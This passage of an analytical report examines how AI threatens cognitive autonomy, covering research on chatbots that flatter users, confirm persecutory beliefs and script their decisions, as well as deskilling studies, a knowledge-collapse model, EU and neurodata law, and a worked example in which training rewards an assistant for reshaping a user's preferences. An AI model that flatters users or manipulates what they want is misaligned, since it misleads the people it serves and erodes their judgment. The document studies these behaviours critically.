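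When beliefs were at risk, users often suspected that relatives, colleagues or the security services were persecuting them, or believed that they themselves were prophets. The chatbot agreed emphatically, sometimes in capital letters, and treated chance events as proof. Most of these conversations escalated. When values were at risk, people typically asked the chatbot to judge a partner or their own conduct. It called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do without asking what they wanted from the relationship. When actions were at risk, it wrote complete scripts, down to how many hours to wait before sending a message.

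In most of these cases users asked for exactly what they got, and they rarely pushed back. Some consulted the chatbot before doing almost anything, even to decide whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance, the user had lost or rejected other sources of support. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The potential for harm was higher in these conversations, and in those where users were strongly attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority.

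Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with AI and found that users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm above average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgment and regretted it. But they stayed above average when the user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings can therefore be used to detect regret, but not problems that users are unaware of.

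In training, developers often decide what to reward using a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers that Anthropic's own preference model rated highest. This neither raised nor substantially lowered the rate of disempowering answers, so the preference model did not correct the behaviour.

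The share of rated conversations with such potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say why, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers also couldn't track individuals across conversations, so their data can't show whether people who ask AI to make every decision become less able to make decisions themselves.

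### Losing the skill itself

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from mathematics lessons. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes over four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints without giving away the answer (Knowledge at Wharton), and a third with only textbooks and notes.

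Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test without it (KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well as the textbook group on the test. The hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning. Judged by practice results alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

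The trial took place in one school, covered one subject for a short time, and measured a skill the pupils were still acquiring rather than the loss of one they already had. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. He told FutureEd, a think tank, that teachers seem to use AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, with very little interaction, and that the results aren't good enough.

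Doctors provide the main evidence that people can lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate of the 19 experienced doctors fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

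If the fall is real, doctors missed growths in actual patients. But the study compared two periods, and the season, the mix of patients or other trends could have changed between them. The Hospitalist reports that after the tool arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, so doctors weren't simply keeping the difficult patients for AI. The decline was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates. The researchers thought this suggested that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but rates would tend to fall anyway in centres that had just had an unusually good three months. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

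The review found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines. In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience. A prospective design suits the question better because the researchers decide what to measure before the doctors start using the tool.

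The most widely reported study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), is also the weakest. It used EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. According to the summary in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who used ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments and showed different patterns of brain connectivity.

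Other researchers have objected to the study's small sample and its analysis of the EEG recordings. The EEG differences also don't show that the brain has lost anything, since someone who does less of the work will show different brain activity while doing it. The memory result is more relevant to autonomy, because a person who can't recall an argument they signed will struggle to defend or revise it.

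Even if all these losses are real, they need not be losses of autonomy. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars (Sharma and colleagues' example), reduces autonomy only if people need that skill to judge or act for themselves. A patient benefits if the doctor and the tool together find more growths than the doctor ever did alone, whichever of them finds a particular growth.

This is a good reply, but in many cases people need the lost skill to check the tool. A doctor who can no longer spot adenomas won't notice one that the AI missed, and a pupil who never learned algebra can't see that a chatbot's solution is wrong. Someone who has forgotten long division can at least tell that a calculator's answer has too many digits. The individual loses little if a colleague or a second system can do the checking, but if nobody can, people have given up control over more than the task itself.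 The most valuable and most general skill is noticing that an answer needs checking. Shaw and Nave's experiments show people failing to use this skill, but neither the mathematics trial nor the colonoscopy study measured whether long use of AI weakens it.

### A model of knowledge collapse

A doctor who has lost a skill can turn to colleagues for help only if some of them have kept it. Acemoglu and colleagues at MIT built a mathematical model of what happens when many people each sensibly choose to learn less. In their model, AI advice can improve each decision now and still destroy the shared knowledge that good decisions depend on.

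In the model, a decision needs both general and specific knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a plain-language summary, gives the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk they can bear. The model assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

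People gain knowledge about their own problem and general knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and, by writing up the solution, adds a little to what all programmers know. The programmer benefits from the fix, but nearly all the benefit of the write-up goes to others. People therefore decide how much effort to put into learning based only on their own problem, and general knowledge grows as a by-product.

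In the model, AI gives specific advice that replaces part of a person's own effort, so people make less effort and the by-product of that effort shrinks. General knowledge encourages effort, because the more of it there is, the more a person gains from studying their own case.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the current stock, measured as the precision with which people know the general facts, the next generation inherits

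*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*)).

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Better AI lowers *e*, which leaves the next generation with a smaller stock of general knowledge. Effort brings less benefit when the stock is smaller, so that generation makes less effort, and the stock falls again.

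Whether this decline stops depends on how much people cut their effort when its benefit falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent fall in the benefit cuts effort by 4 per cent. When the stock of knowledge, *X*, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², and the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If a small stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to 25 per cent of its earlier level. With an elasticity of 3, people's actual effort falls only to about 35 per cent, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to about 18 per cent, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

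If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge therefore settles at a positive level, though a lower one the better the AI becomes. If it is above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed. Past a certain accuracy no starting amount is enough, and the long-run stock drops abruptly to zero.

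In the model, people's welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate, even when the elasticity is below 4. Nobody is misled, and each person uses the advice in the best possible way. The harm comes from what they all stop contributing.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive two remedies from their model. The first is to pool human knowledge more effectively. In the model this always helps, but the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the number of people pooling their knowledge, so each further improvement in AI requires multiplying that number. The second is to make AI advice deliberately less precise. A regulator would first block the advice completely until general knowledge recovered, then allow it up to a fixed level of accuracy.

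*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this second remedy politically infeasible. A regulator would have to tell today's patients to accept worse medical advice so that later generations would know more. The paper prefers better pooling of validated human knowledge.

It also objects that nobody has measured the elasticity that the prediction of collapse depends on, and that people have often raised alarms about what new technologies do to the mind. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that each generation in the model lives alone, makes one choice and disappears. In real societies, older people who learned before AI live alongside the young and teach them. Robbins thinks this would change the model's results about stability. Such teaching would surely slow a collapse, but today's young people are the next generation of teachers, and they can pass on only what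 they have learned.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, AI systems already make discoveries that people had not made. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for this, the stock of knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero. They also let AI help pool what people know, and find that general knowledge still disappears as AI's advice becomes very accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough.

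If AI does supply plenty of general knowledge, decisions could remain excellent, which would be a good outcome by the model's standard. Cognitive autonomy would still be in trouble, because someone who doubted an AI system's advice would find that AI systems had also produced the theory behind it, and that few people understood that theory well enough to disagree. The objection that gives the most reason to expect good decisions therefore gives much less reason to expect that people would keep control over them.

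There is some evidence that AI advice reduces public contributions to shared knowledge. After ChatGPT appeared, public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 per cent, a figure that *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* accepts as documented. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics that ChatGPT handles well. The decline on Stack Overflow doesn't show that programmers know less, since the site may have already answered many of the questions they stopped asking.

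### Thinking alike

Shared knowledge can also suffer if people keep contributing to it but all contribute similar things. Kosmyna and colleagues found that essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than essays written without it. This finding is more convincing than their brain recordings because it concerns the essays themselves. However, it comes from one small experiment on short essays, and people often write alike without AI, for instance when they share a teacher.

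Groups catch mistakes through differences in their members' judgement, so they catch fewer when everyone thinks alike. Suppose a council of 25 votes on yes/no questions that have a right answer, and each member, judging independently, is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 25 instead adopt the answer of one AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each councillor becomes more accurate, but the council is now right only 90 per cent of the time. Real councillors share newspapers and party loyalties, so their judgements are less independent and the loss would be smaller. The example still shows how advice that improves each person's accuracy can make the group's decisions worse, and no councillor could detect the loss from their own record.

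*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence them. It compares one global system with several local ones, each trained on nearby or specialised data. The local systems reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. A system that updates too quickly on people's current beliefs also can't be relied on to improve learning. This suggests that the number of independent AI systems matters as well as how good each one is.

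### Culture that no longer depends on people

In the model of knowledge collapse, people still make the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if they don't. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI systems will progressively outcompete people in work and in making culturally important things. As people become less central to the economy and culture, they will lose the ability to keep both in line with human values, even if no AI system ever tries to take control.

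Culture matters to cognitive autonomy because people form their beliefs and values mostly from what they hear, read and watch. Songs, stories and arguments, including false or cruel ones, have always spread only if people found them worth remembering and repeating. If AI systems write the articles, choose which ones to recommend and summarise them for other AI systems, an idea can spread widely before any person has thought about it. People's reactions would then have much less influence over which ideas survive.

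Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage. Before people compete with AI systems working alone, they will compete with people who use AI. If those people let the AI make their value judgments, and work faster and more cheaply than people who make their own, then more and more important work will reflect values that no one fully holds, though it will still carry a human name. People's lives may also drift, because someone who acts on values taken from an AI ends up in a job or a marriage that reflects them, and then judges the next decision from that position.

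AI authorship alone may not remove culture from human influence, because most people have never made the culture they live in. A small number of writers, priests and broadcasters made it, and the rest chose what to listen to. People can keep that role even if AI writes the songs, but only if they go on choosing for themselves. An audience that asks a chatbot what to read and what to think of it has begun to give up that choice.

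Nobody has measured how far this has gone, and the argument is a forecast about systems that are still changing. People could respond by valuing human work more highly, as they do with handmade goods. In the model of knowledge collapse, better pooling of human knowledge could reverse a decline in learning, at least while enough people can still contribute. The change forecast here could be harder to reverse, because people would have much less to bargain with if institutions no longer needed their work or attention.

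## Legal rights and public rules that protect thinking

People who are less capable than AI need outside protection to stay in control of their thinking, and the law is one possible source. International law already protects thought more strongly than speech or privacy. This protection has made little practical difference, and its drafters were worried about states that persecuted scientists and dissidents, not companies that sell conversational AI. Newer rules are narrower but easier to apply. Some ban certain kinds of manipulative AI, some protect data recorded from the brain, and others keep particular tasks and decisions in human hands.

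### An absolute right that courts rarely use

The existing human right to freedom of thought protects a person's inner thinking from interference. It appears in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. The UN Human Rights Committee explained in *General comment No. 22* (1993) that states may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but may not restrict thought itself, even in a national emergency. Nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts, and the right covers thoughts on every subject, not just religion.

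A government can justify interfering with most rights if it has a good enough reason, but no reason justifies interfering with freedom of thought. Cases therefore depend on what counts as interference, and there is very little law on that. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, his report as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found that international law doesn't define "thought". With one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee had decided every complaint about freedom of thought under some other right. The European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question.

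Judges have understandable reasons for this. Governments that punish people for their thoughts usually jail or censor them, so a court can rule on the jailing or the censorship. An absolute right is also awkward to apply to influence. If a court held that a form of persuasion interfered with thought, no benefit could justify using it, and an effective public health campaign might be as unlawful as brainwashing.

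Shaheed tried to define the right more clearly. He proposed that it protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them, and from having them impermissibly altered, and that it may also oblige states to create conditions in which people can think freely. For AI, the protection against alteration matters most. Shaheed writes that coercion, modification, and manipulation violate this protection. Coercion uses force or threats, modification acts directly on the brain without free and informed consent, and manipulation controls psychological processes. Ordinary persuasion does not violate it.

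To tell manipulation from persuasion, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the attempt to influence them, whether the influencer used greater power to promote one narrative to the exclusion of others, and whether there was harm. He reports that some commentators think a violation requires harm, while others think harm only makes a violation worse.

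The nurse whose assistant kept bringing up money would have an arguable case under this test. She agreed to talk about work, not to have her priorities changed, and she didn't notice it happening. But human rights treaties bind states. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz points out in the UOC interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have* that the treaties don't bind companies directly, though governments must protect people from them. The nurse could therefore complain only that her government had failed to regulate the assistant's maker.

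In 2014, Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed closing that gap with a right to mental self-determination. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) summarises it as a right that would protect people from severe interference with their minds by the state and by third parties, and would include freedom from mental manipulation. Doctors already need a patient's consent to operate, and this right would extend the same principle to the mind. Because it covers third parties, it could apply to companies.

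Bublitz opposes creating a separate set of "neurorights" because he thinks courts and UN bodies should strengthen the existing rights to freedom of thought and mental integrity. He would prohibit technological interventions in the mind without consent, except in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggests that severe interference might need new criminal offences. He would judge influence in general case by case, considering how much control and awareness people have, whether the influence bypasses rational thinking, and whether it exploits their weaknesses. An implant that altered someone's mood without consent would clearly be illegal, while a chatbot that altered it by talking would have to be judged by these criteria.

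*The Right to Mental Autonomy* proposes the more general principle that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. This right would forbid any influence that doesn't work through reasons, whether it comes from a drug or a conversation. A chatbot that lied would presumably violate it. It is less clear whether a chatbot that overwhelmed a listener with true facts, as the most persuasive AI systems nearly do, would violate it, because each fact is a reason.

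Cognitive liberty overlaps with freedom of thought but also covers the choice to alter one's own mind. Some advocates told Shaheed that states that arbitrarily ban mind-altering drugs in effect censor certain thoughts. If courts accepted this right, it would protect chatbot users from manipulation, but it would also protect their choice to keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them.

### What the EU prohibits

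Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal rule on AI influence, and two of its bans deal with such influence. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, writes that the Article's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act.

The first, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if a case meets all of its conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains these conditions using guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025.

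1. **Technique.** The AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice is subliminal. Exploiting people's biases or psychological weaknesses is manipulative, and the company need not have intended any harm.
2. **Distorted behaviour.** The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. Minor influence isn't enough, and a system may appeal to emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information.
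3. **Impaired decision.** The distortion must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

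The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Like the first ban, it requires substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not separately require an impaired decision. The Commission's examples include a toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

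The guidelines do not bind courts, and until judges rule on cases nobody can be sure how much impairment is "appreciable". Enforcement has been slow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges that member states were late in setting up their governance frameworks. No regulator seems to have fined anyone for AI manipulation so far.

The amendment left both manipulation bans unchanged and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as their start date. A company breaks the new bans if its system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Unlike the manipulation bans, they do not require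 anyone to show that the images changed a victim's decisions or caused significant harm.

### Three cases

Suppose an online shop uses an AI sales agent that pretends to be a neutral adviser, invents deadlines and exploits customers' fears. Suppose also that a companion chatbot tells its users they are right about nearly everything, because its developers trained it on user ratings and users rate agreement highly. Finally, suppose an assistant gives honest, accurate answers and admits uncertainty, but its users gradually stop questioning it.

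| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Covert sales agent | Flattering companion | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if sales rise substantially as a result | In some users | Users change, but no banned technique causes it |
| Impaired decision | Yes, for customers who would not otherwise have bought | Hard to show | Possibly, but no banned technique causes it |
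| Significant harm | Depends on the product | In severe cases | Possible, but not enough alone |
| Does the ban apply? | When the losses are large | In the worst cases | No |

The sales agent meets the first three conditions easily, so its legality depends on what it sells. If it talks people into loans they can't repay, the ban applies. If it persuades a million customers to spend €20 each on a useless gadget, they lose €20 million in total, but probably none of them suffers significant harm. The Commission counts scale as a factor, but each person's loss must still be material, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An older consumer law, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, covers the gadget better because a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

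Akbulut and colleagues raise a related objection from the developer's side. The Act defines manipulation mainly by its harmful results, but small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and before release a company can observe its system's behavior more reliably than it can predict the effects on users. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum thinks that profiling voters for political messages could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. An AI system that misled enough voters to swing an election might therefore escape the ban, unless a court treated the election result itself as harm to a group.

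The first difficulty with the flattering companion is whether flattery that emerged in training counts as a purposeful technique. The company's lack of intent does not rule this out, but the guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. A company that measured flattery and tried to reduce it would have a good defence, unlike one that noticed its ratings rising and did not investigate why.

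Causation is even harder to prove. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users typically raised the suspicion first and the chatbot confirmed it. A user who leaves a partner after months of such conversations might have left anyway. The ban is most likely to reach extreme cases. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes chatbots that promote self-harm or incentivise violence. The law firm Wiggin quotes another example from the guidelines, of chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities to get people to adopt unhealthy habits.

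The second ban may not help the companion's most dependent users. Under Article 5(1)(b), a fifteen-year-old's age counts as a vulnerability, but loneliness, grief and a recent divorce do not, unless they come with a disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The first ban can cover people with other weaknesses, but the regulator has to prove that the companion uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

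The honest assistant doesn't meet the first condition for a ban, and it shouldn't, because it would be absurd to ban a system for being reliable and popular. Its occasional false statements would also be legal, because the guidelines exempt misleading output caused by hallucination if the provider has warned users that it can happen. Yet its users could lose more control over their thinking than the gadget buyers did, since they may come to hold opinions they can't explain and lack the skills to check. Of the conditions for control set out earlier, Article 5 mainly protects freedom from manipulation and does very little for competence.

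One other provision of the Act addressed competence, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Companies that made or used AI systems originally had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, meaning they understood the systems well enough to use them in an informed way. Companies now only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. Lawmakers said they made the change because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. Neither version covered members of the public using a chatbot at home.

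### Laws about brain data

Several governments have made rules for neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter activity in the nervous system. Chile was the first, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The first major test came from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change. He bought a headset that records the brain's electrical signals from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. Emotiv kept his recordings, but he could not export them without paying for a subscription. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data.

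In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws generally give people more say over how companies collect, use and share recordings of their nervous systems. They fill part of a gap in federal law. Hailee Carter (2026) explains in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* that the main US health privacy law applies only to certain medical organisations, not to firms selling headsets to consumers.

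UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation does not legally bind member states.

These measures protect people from having their brain signals taken, but do much less to protect them from influence, even by the same device. Carter finds this problem in Singapore, which regulates both medicine and cybersecurity strictly. The data protection law covers disclosure, the health regulator checks for physical injury, and the cybersecurity agency protects networks. A headset that encrypted its data and never hurt anyone could still nudge its wearer towards riskier decisions without breaking any of these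 rules, though Carter's examples of this are hypothetical.

The gap is wider for conversation, because no device touches the brain. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. After a year of evening conversations, an assistant might know more about the nurse's fears than any headset on sale could detect, but none of that knowledge would count as neural data. Ordinary privacy law would still cover her transcripts, but it mostly regulates what companies do with information and has much less to do with whether what they say to her is fair.

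The right to freedom of thought could help here if it covered chatbot transcripts. Shaheed notes that some scholars count diaries, search histories and the contents of smartphones as thought, which follows from the view that such tools are part of the mind. He warns that absolute protection for them would cause complications in the justice system. For example, a court could never order the disclosure of a chatbot log, even if someone had used the chatbot to plan a murder. Treating the logs as private, with exceptions, seems more sensible, and that is roughly their legal status now.

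### Keeping practice and decisions with people

Some rules instead try to make sure that people still do certain things themselves. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

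These bans cover honest assistants, which Article 5 does not. Bastani and colleagues' Turkish mathematics trial supports the worry behind the bans, but it also counts against a complete ban, since the chatbot that only gave hints did not lower pupils' test scores. The case for starting strictly is stronger for young children, who are less able to check an answer. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of education researchers suggested limiting AI's role at first and expanding it as pupils and teachers gain skill and confidence. School rules also don't apply at home, so homework remains exposed to AI use unless teachers change what they set.

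A school can make pupils practise, but employers who adopt AI want the work done quickly, so lawmakers have tried to keep people in charge of important decisions by requiring human oversight. Under the AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams, so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The overseers need training and authority, and the Act warns about the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. These duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but the amendment delayed them to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

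Human oversight works only if overseers notice errors, and the evidence suggests they often don't. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who consulted a chatbot rejected its wrong answers only about 20 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent with pay and immediate feedback. If officials did no better, they would approve 58 to 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations. Trained officials may well do better than volunteers solving puzzles, but they also work under time pressure, rarely learn whether they were right, and may have to justify any disagreement. Doctors' final say over prescriptions is only a formality if they can lose their licences after prescribing more than NarxCare advises.

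Viberg and colleagues conclude that oversight is necessary but not sufficient, and that institutions under pressure to cut costs have reasons to automate fully. They cite the principle that people's responsibility should match their actual capacity for control. An official who has two minutes per file and no access to the evidence can't exercise oversight, and calling that official the decision-maker mainly lets the institution shift blame onto them.

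The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a stricter rule for the US government. An identifiable person would review every life-altering decision that an AI system makes and document their reasons for approving or rejecting it. Agencies would also publish lists of the AI systems they use, with their known limits and ways to appeal. Requiring reasons for approval is valuable because agreeing would be easier if only disagreement needed an explanation. Officials could still ask an AI system to write their reasons, so appeals matter more than written reasons. People have some protection, even when the first reviewer deferred to the AI system, if they can appeal to someone with the power and time to reconsider the decision.

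The paper also proposes that Congress link federal school funding to teaching pupils how to use AI without giving up their own judgment. Some object that such rules would slow the United States down in its race with China. The paper responds that winning also means keeping accountable government and people who can think, but this doesn't show that the rules wouldn't slow the country down.

Laws on companion chatbots apply to private conversations that oversight rules do not cover. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law also protects children, including by requiring reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue.

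These are sensible protections against the worst outcomes, but telling people that they are talking to an AI system may not weaken its influence. In the conspiracy experiments, the conversations changed beliefs whether or not participants thought their partner was human. Users who see a reminder every three hours also don't learn from it that the chatbot agrees with everyone. The Chinese rules that forbid companies to engineer emotional dependence address the problem more directly, because they cover what the product does as well as what it discloses.

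### Objections

Many people, especially in the United States, will object that these laws restrict speech, since users have an interest in reading a chatbot's output even if no human wrote it. The objection is strongest against rules about content. A ban on "manipulative" political arguments, for example, would invite censorship. The objection is much weaker against rules that forbid a seller to pose as a neutral adviser, since fraud law already does something similar. EU lawmakers defended the 2026 bans on sexual images partly by arguing that the bans were narrow, covering only realistic images of identifiable people who had not consented. Manipulation has no boundary that clear, so laws against it need to focus on lies, hidden goals and concealed identity. American courts have not settled how far free speech protections cover chatbots. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death,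 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

Shaheed reports a related fear that if the right to freedom of thought required states to create ideal conditions for thinking, some might use that duty to justify propaganda and re-education. This is a good reason to prefer rules that don't specify what people should believe. A ban on hidden sponsorship, for example, applies equally to a chatbot that praises the government and one that attacks it. A government that took on a duty to promote "healthy" opinions would treat the two differently, and would become one of the manipulators that the right should protect people against.

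The charge of paternalism applies mainly to the companion laws. Adults choose flattering friends, and Bye and Kuhlmann argue that regulators have no authority to overrule a person's attachment to a chatbot. But most of the rules don't restrict that choice. An adult in California can talk to a companion all night, and the law only requires the company not to pass it off as a person and to respond if the user is in danger. Rules on design go further, but they can also protect choice, because someone who wants honest advice and gets flattery did not choose the flattery. A law could let adults ask for a flattering companion but bar companies from making flattery the hidden default.

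The strongest objection to Article 5 is that harm is hard to prove. A regulator must show that a technique led to a decision and that the decision led to a serious loss, but people rarely know why they changed their minds. Experiments could partly solve this problem. Nobody can prove that a particular customer would have refused a loan without the AI agent, but a regulator can randomly assign some customers to the agent and others to plain information, then compare how many borrow. The ban requires only that harm be reasonably likely, so evidence about groups should be enough. Experiments would not help with changes that take years, such as the loss of a skill, because the harm would appear too late for anyone to prevent it.

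For those cases it would be better to regulate conduct without waiting for harm. One way is to create the duty of loyalty that Radsch finds missing. A lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side has done wrong even if the client wins, and a law could treat an assistant's maker the same way when it steers users towards its own products. Another way is to follow the 2026 bans, which make a company liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable misuse. Under either approach, regulators would not have to work out what a user was thinking, but a flattering chatbot with no sponsor could satisfy a duty of loyalty and still mislead people.

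Finally, the most influential AI systems often come from companies in other countries. The EU AI Act covers these companies if they offer their systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Legal claims over foreign companies can have real effects, because a company with paying customers in a country could lose business there. Chile's court ruled against a Californian company, and in 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

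Regulators lose that leverage when there is no company to fine. Anyone can download a capable open model, remove its safeguards and run it from a place where European regulators have no power. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that modest further training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Regulators can still act against the advertisers, app stores and political campaigns that bring such a system to the public, but usually only after people have talked to it.

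## Designing AI systems to leave judgment with the user

Regulators usually act after people have talked to an AI system, but developers can act earlier because they decide what the system learns and how it presents its answers. Their hardest problem is in training, where they reward chatbots partly for answers that people approve of. A system can earn the same reward by giving better advice or by making people easier to please.

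### When it pays to change the user

Suppose the nurse rates each conversation with her assistant out of 10, and training rewards the total over ten conversations. Accurate advice would include some things she would rather not hear, so she would rate each conversation 6, for a total of 60. The assistant could instead spend the first two conversations persuading her that second-guessing her decisions is only a symptom of stress. She would find this annoying and rate those two conversations 3 each. After that she would want reassurance more than scrutiny, and she would rate the other eight 8 each. The total would be 70, so training would favour this approach even though nobody at the company wanted it.

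Over *n* conversations, accurate advice earns a reward of 6*n*, while changing the user first earns 6 + 8(*n* − 2), or 8*n* − 10. The totals are equal at five conversations, and changing the user earns more from the sixth onwards. A developer could remove this incentive by rewarding each conversation separately, but flattery would still be rewarded because it earns approval at once.

Training a system to maximize results over a short period can create incentives that a longer period removes, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust later recommendations less. Training that counts only today's clicks rewards clickbait, but counting results over a longer period can reveal the loss of trust. YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason.

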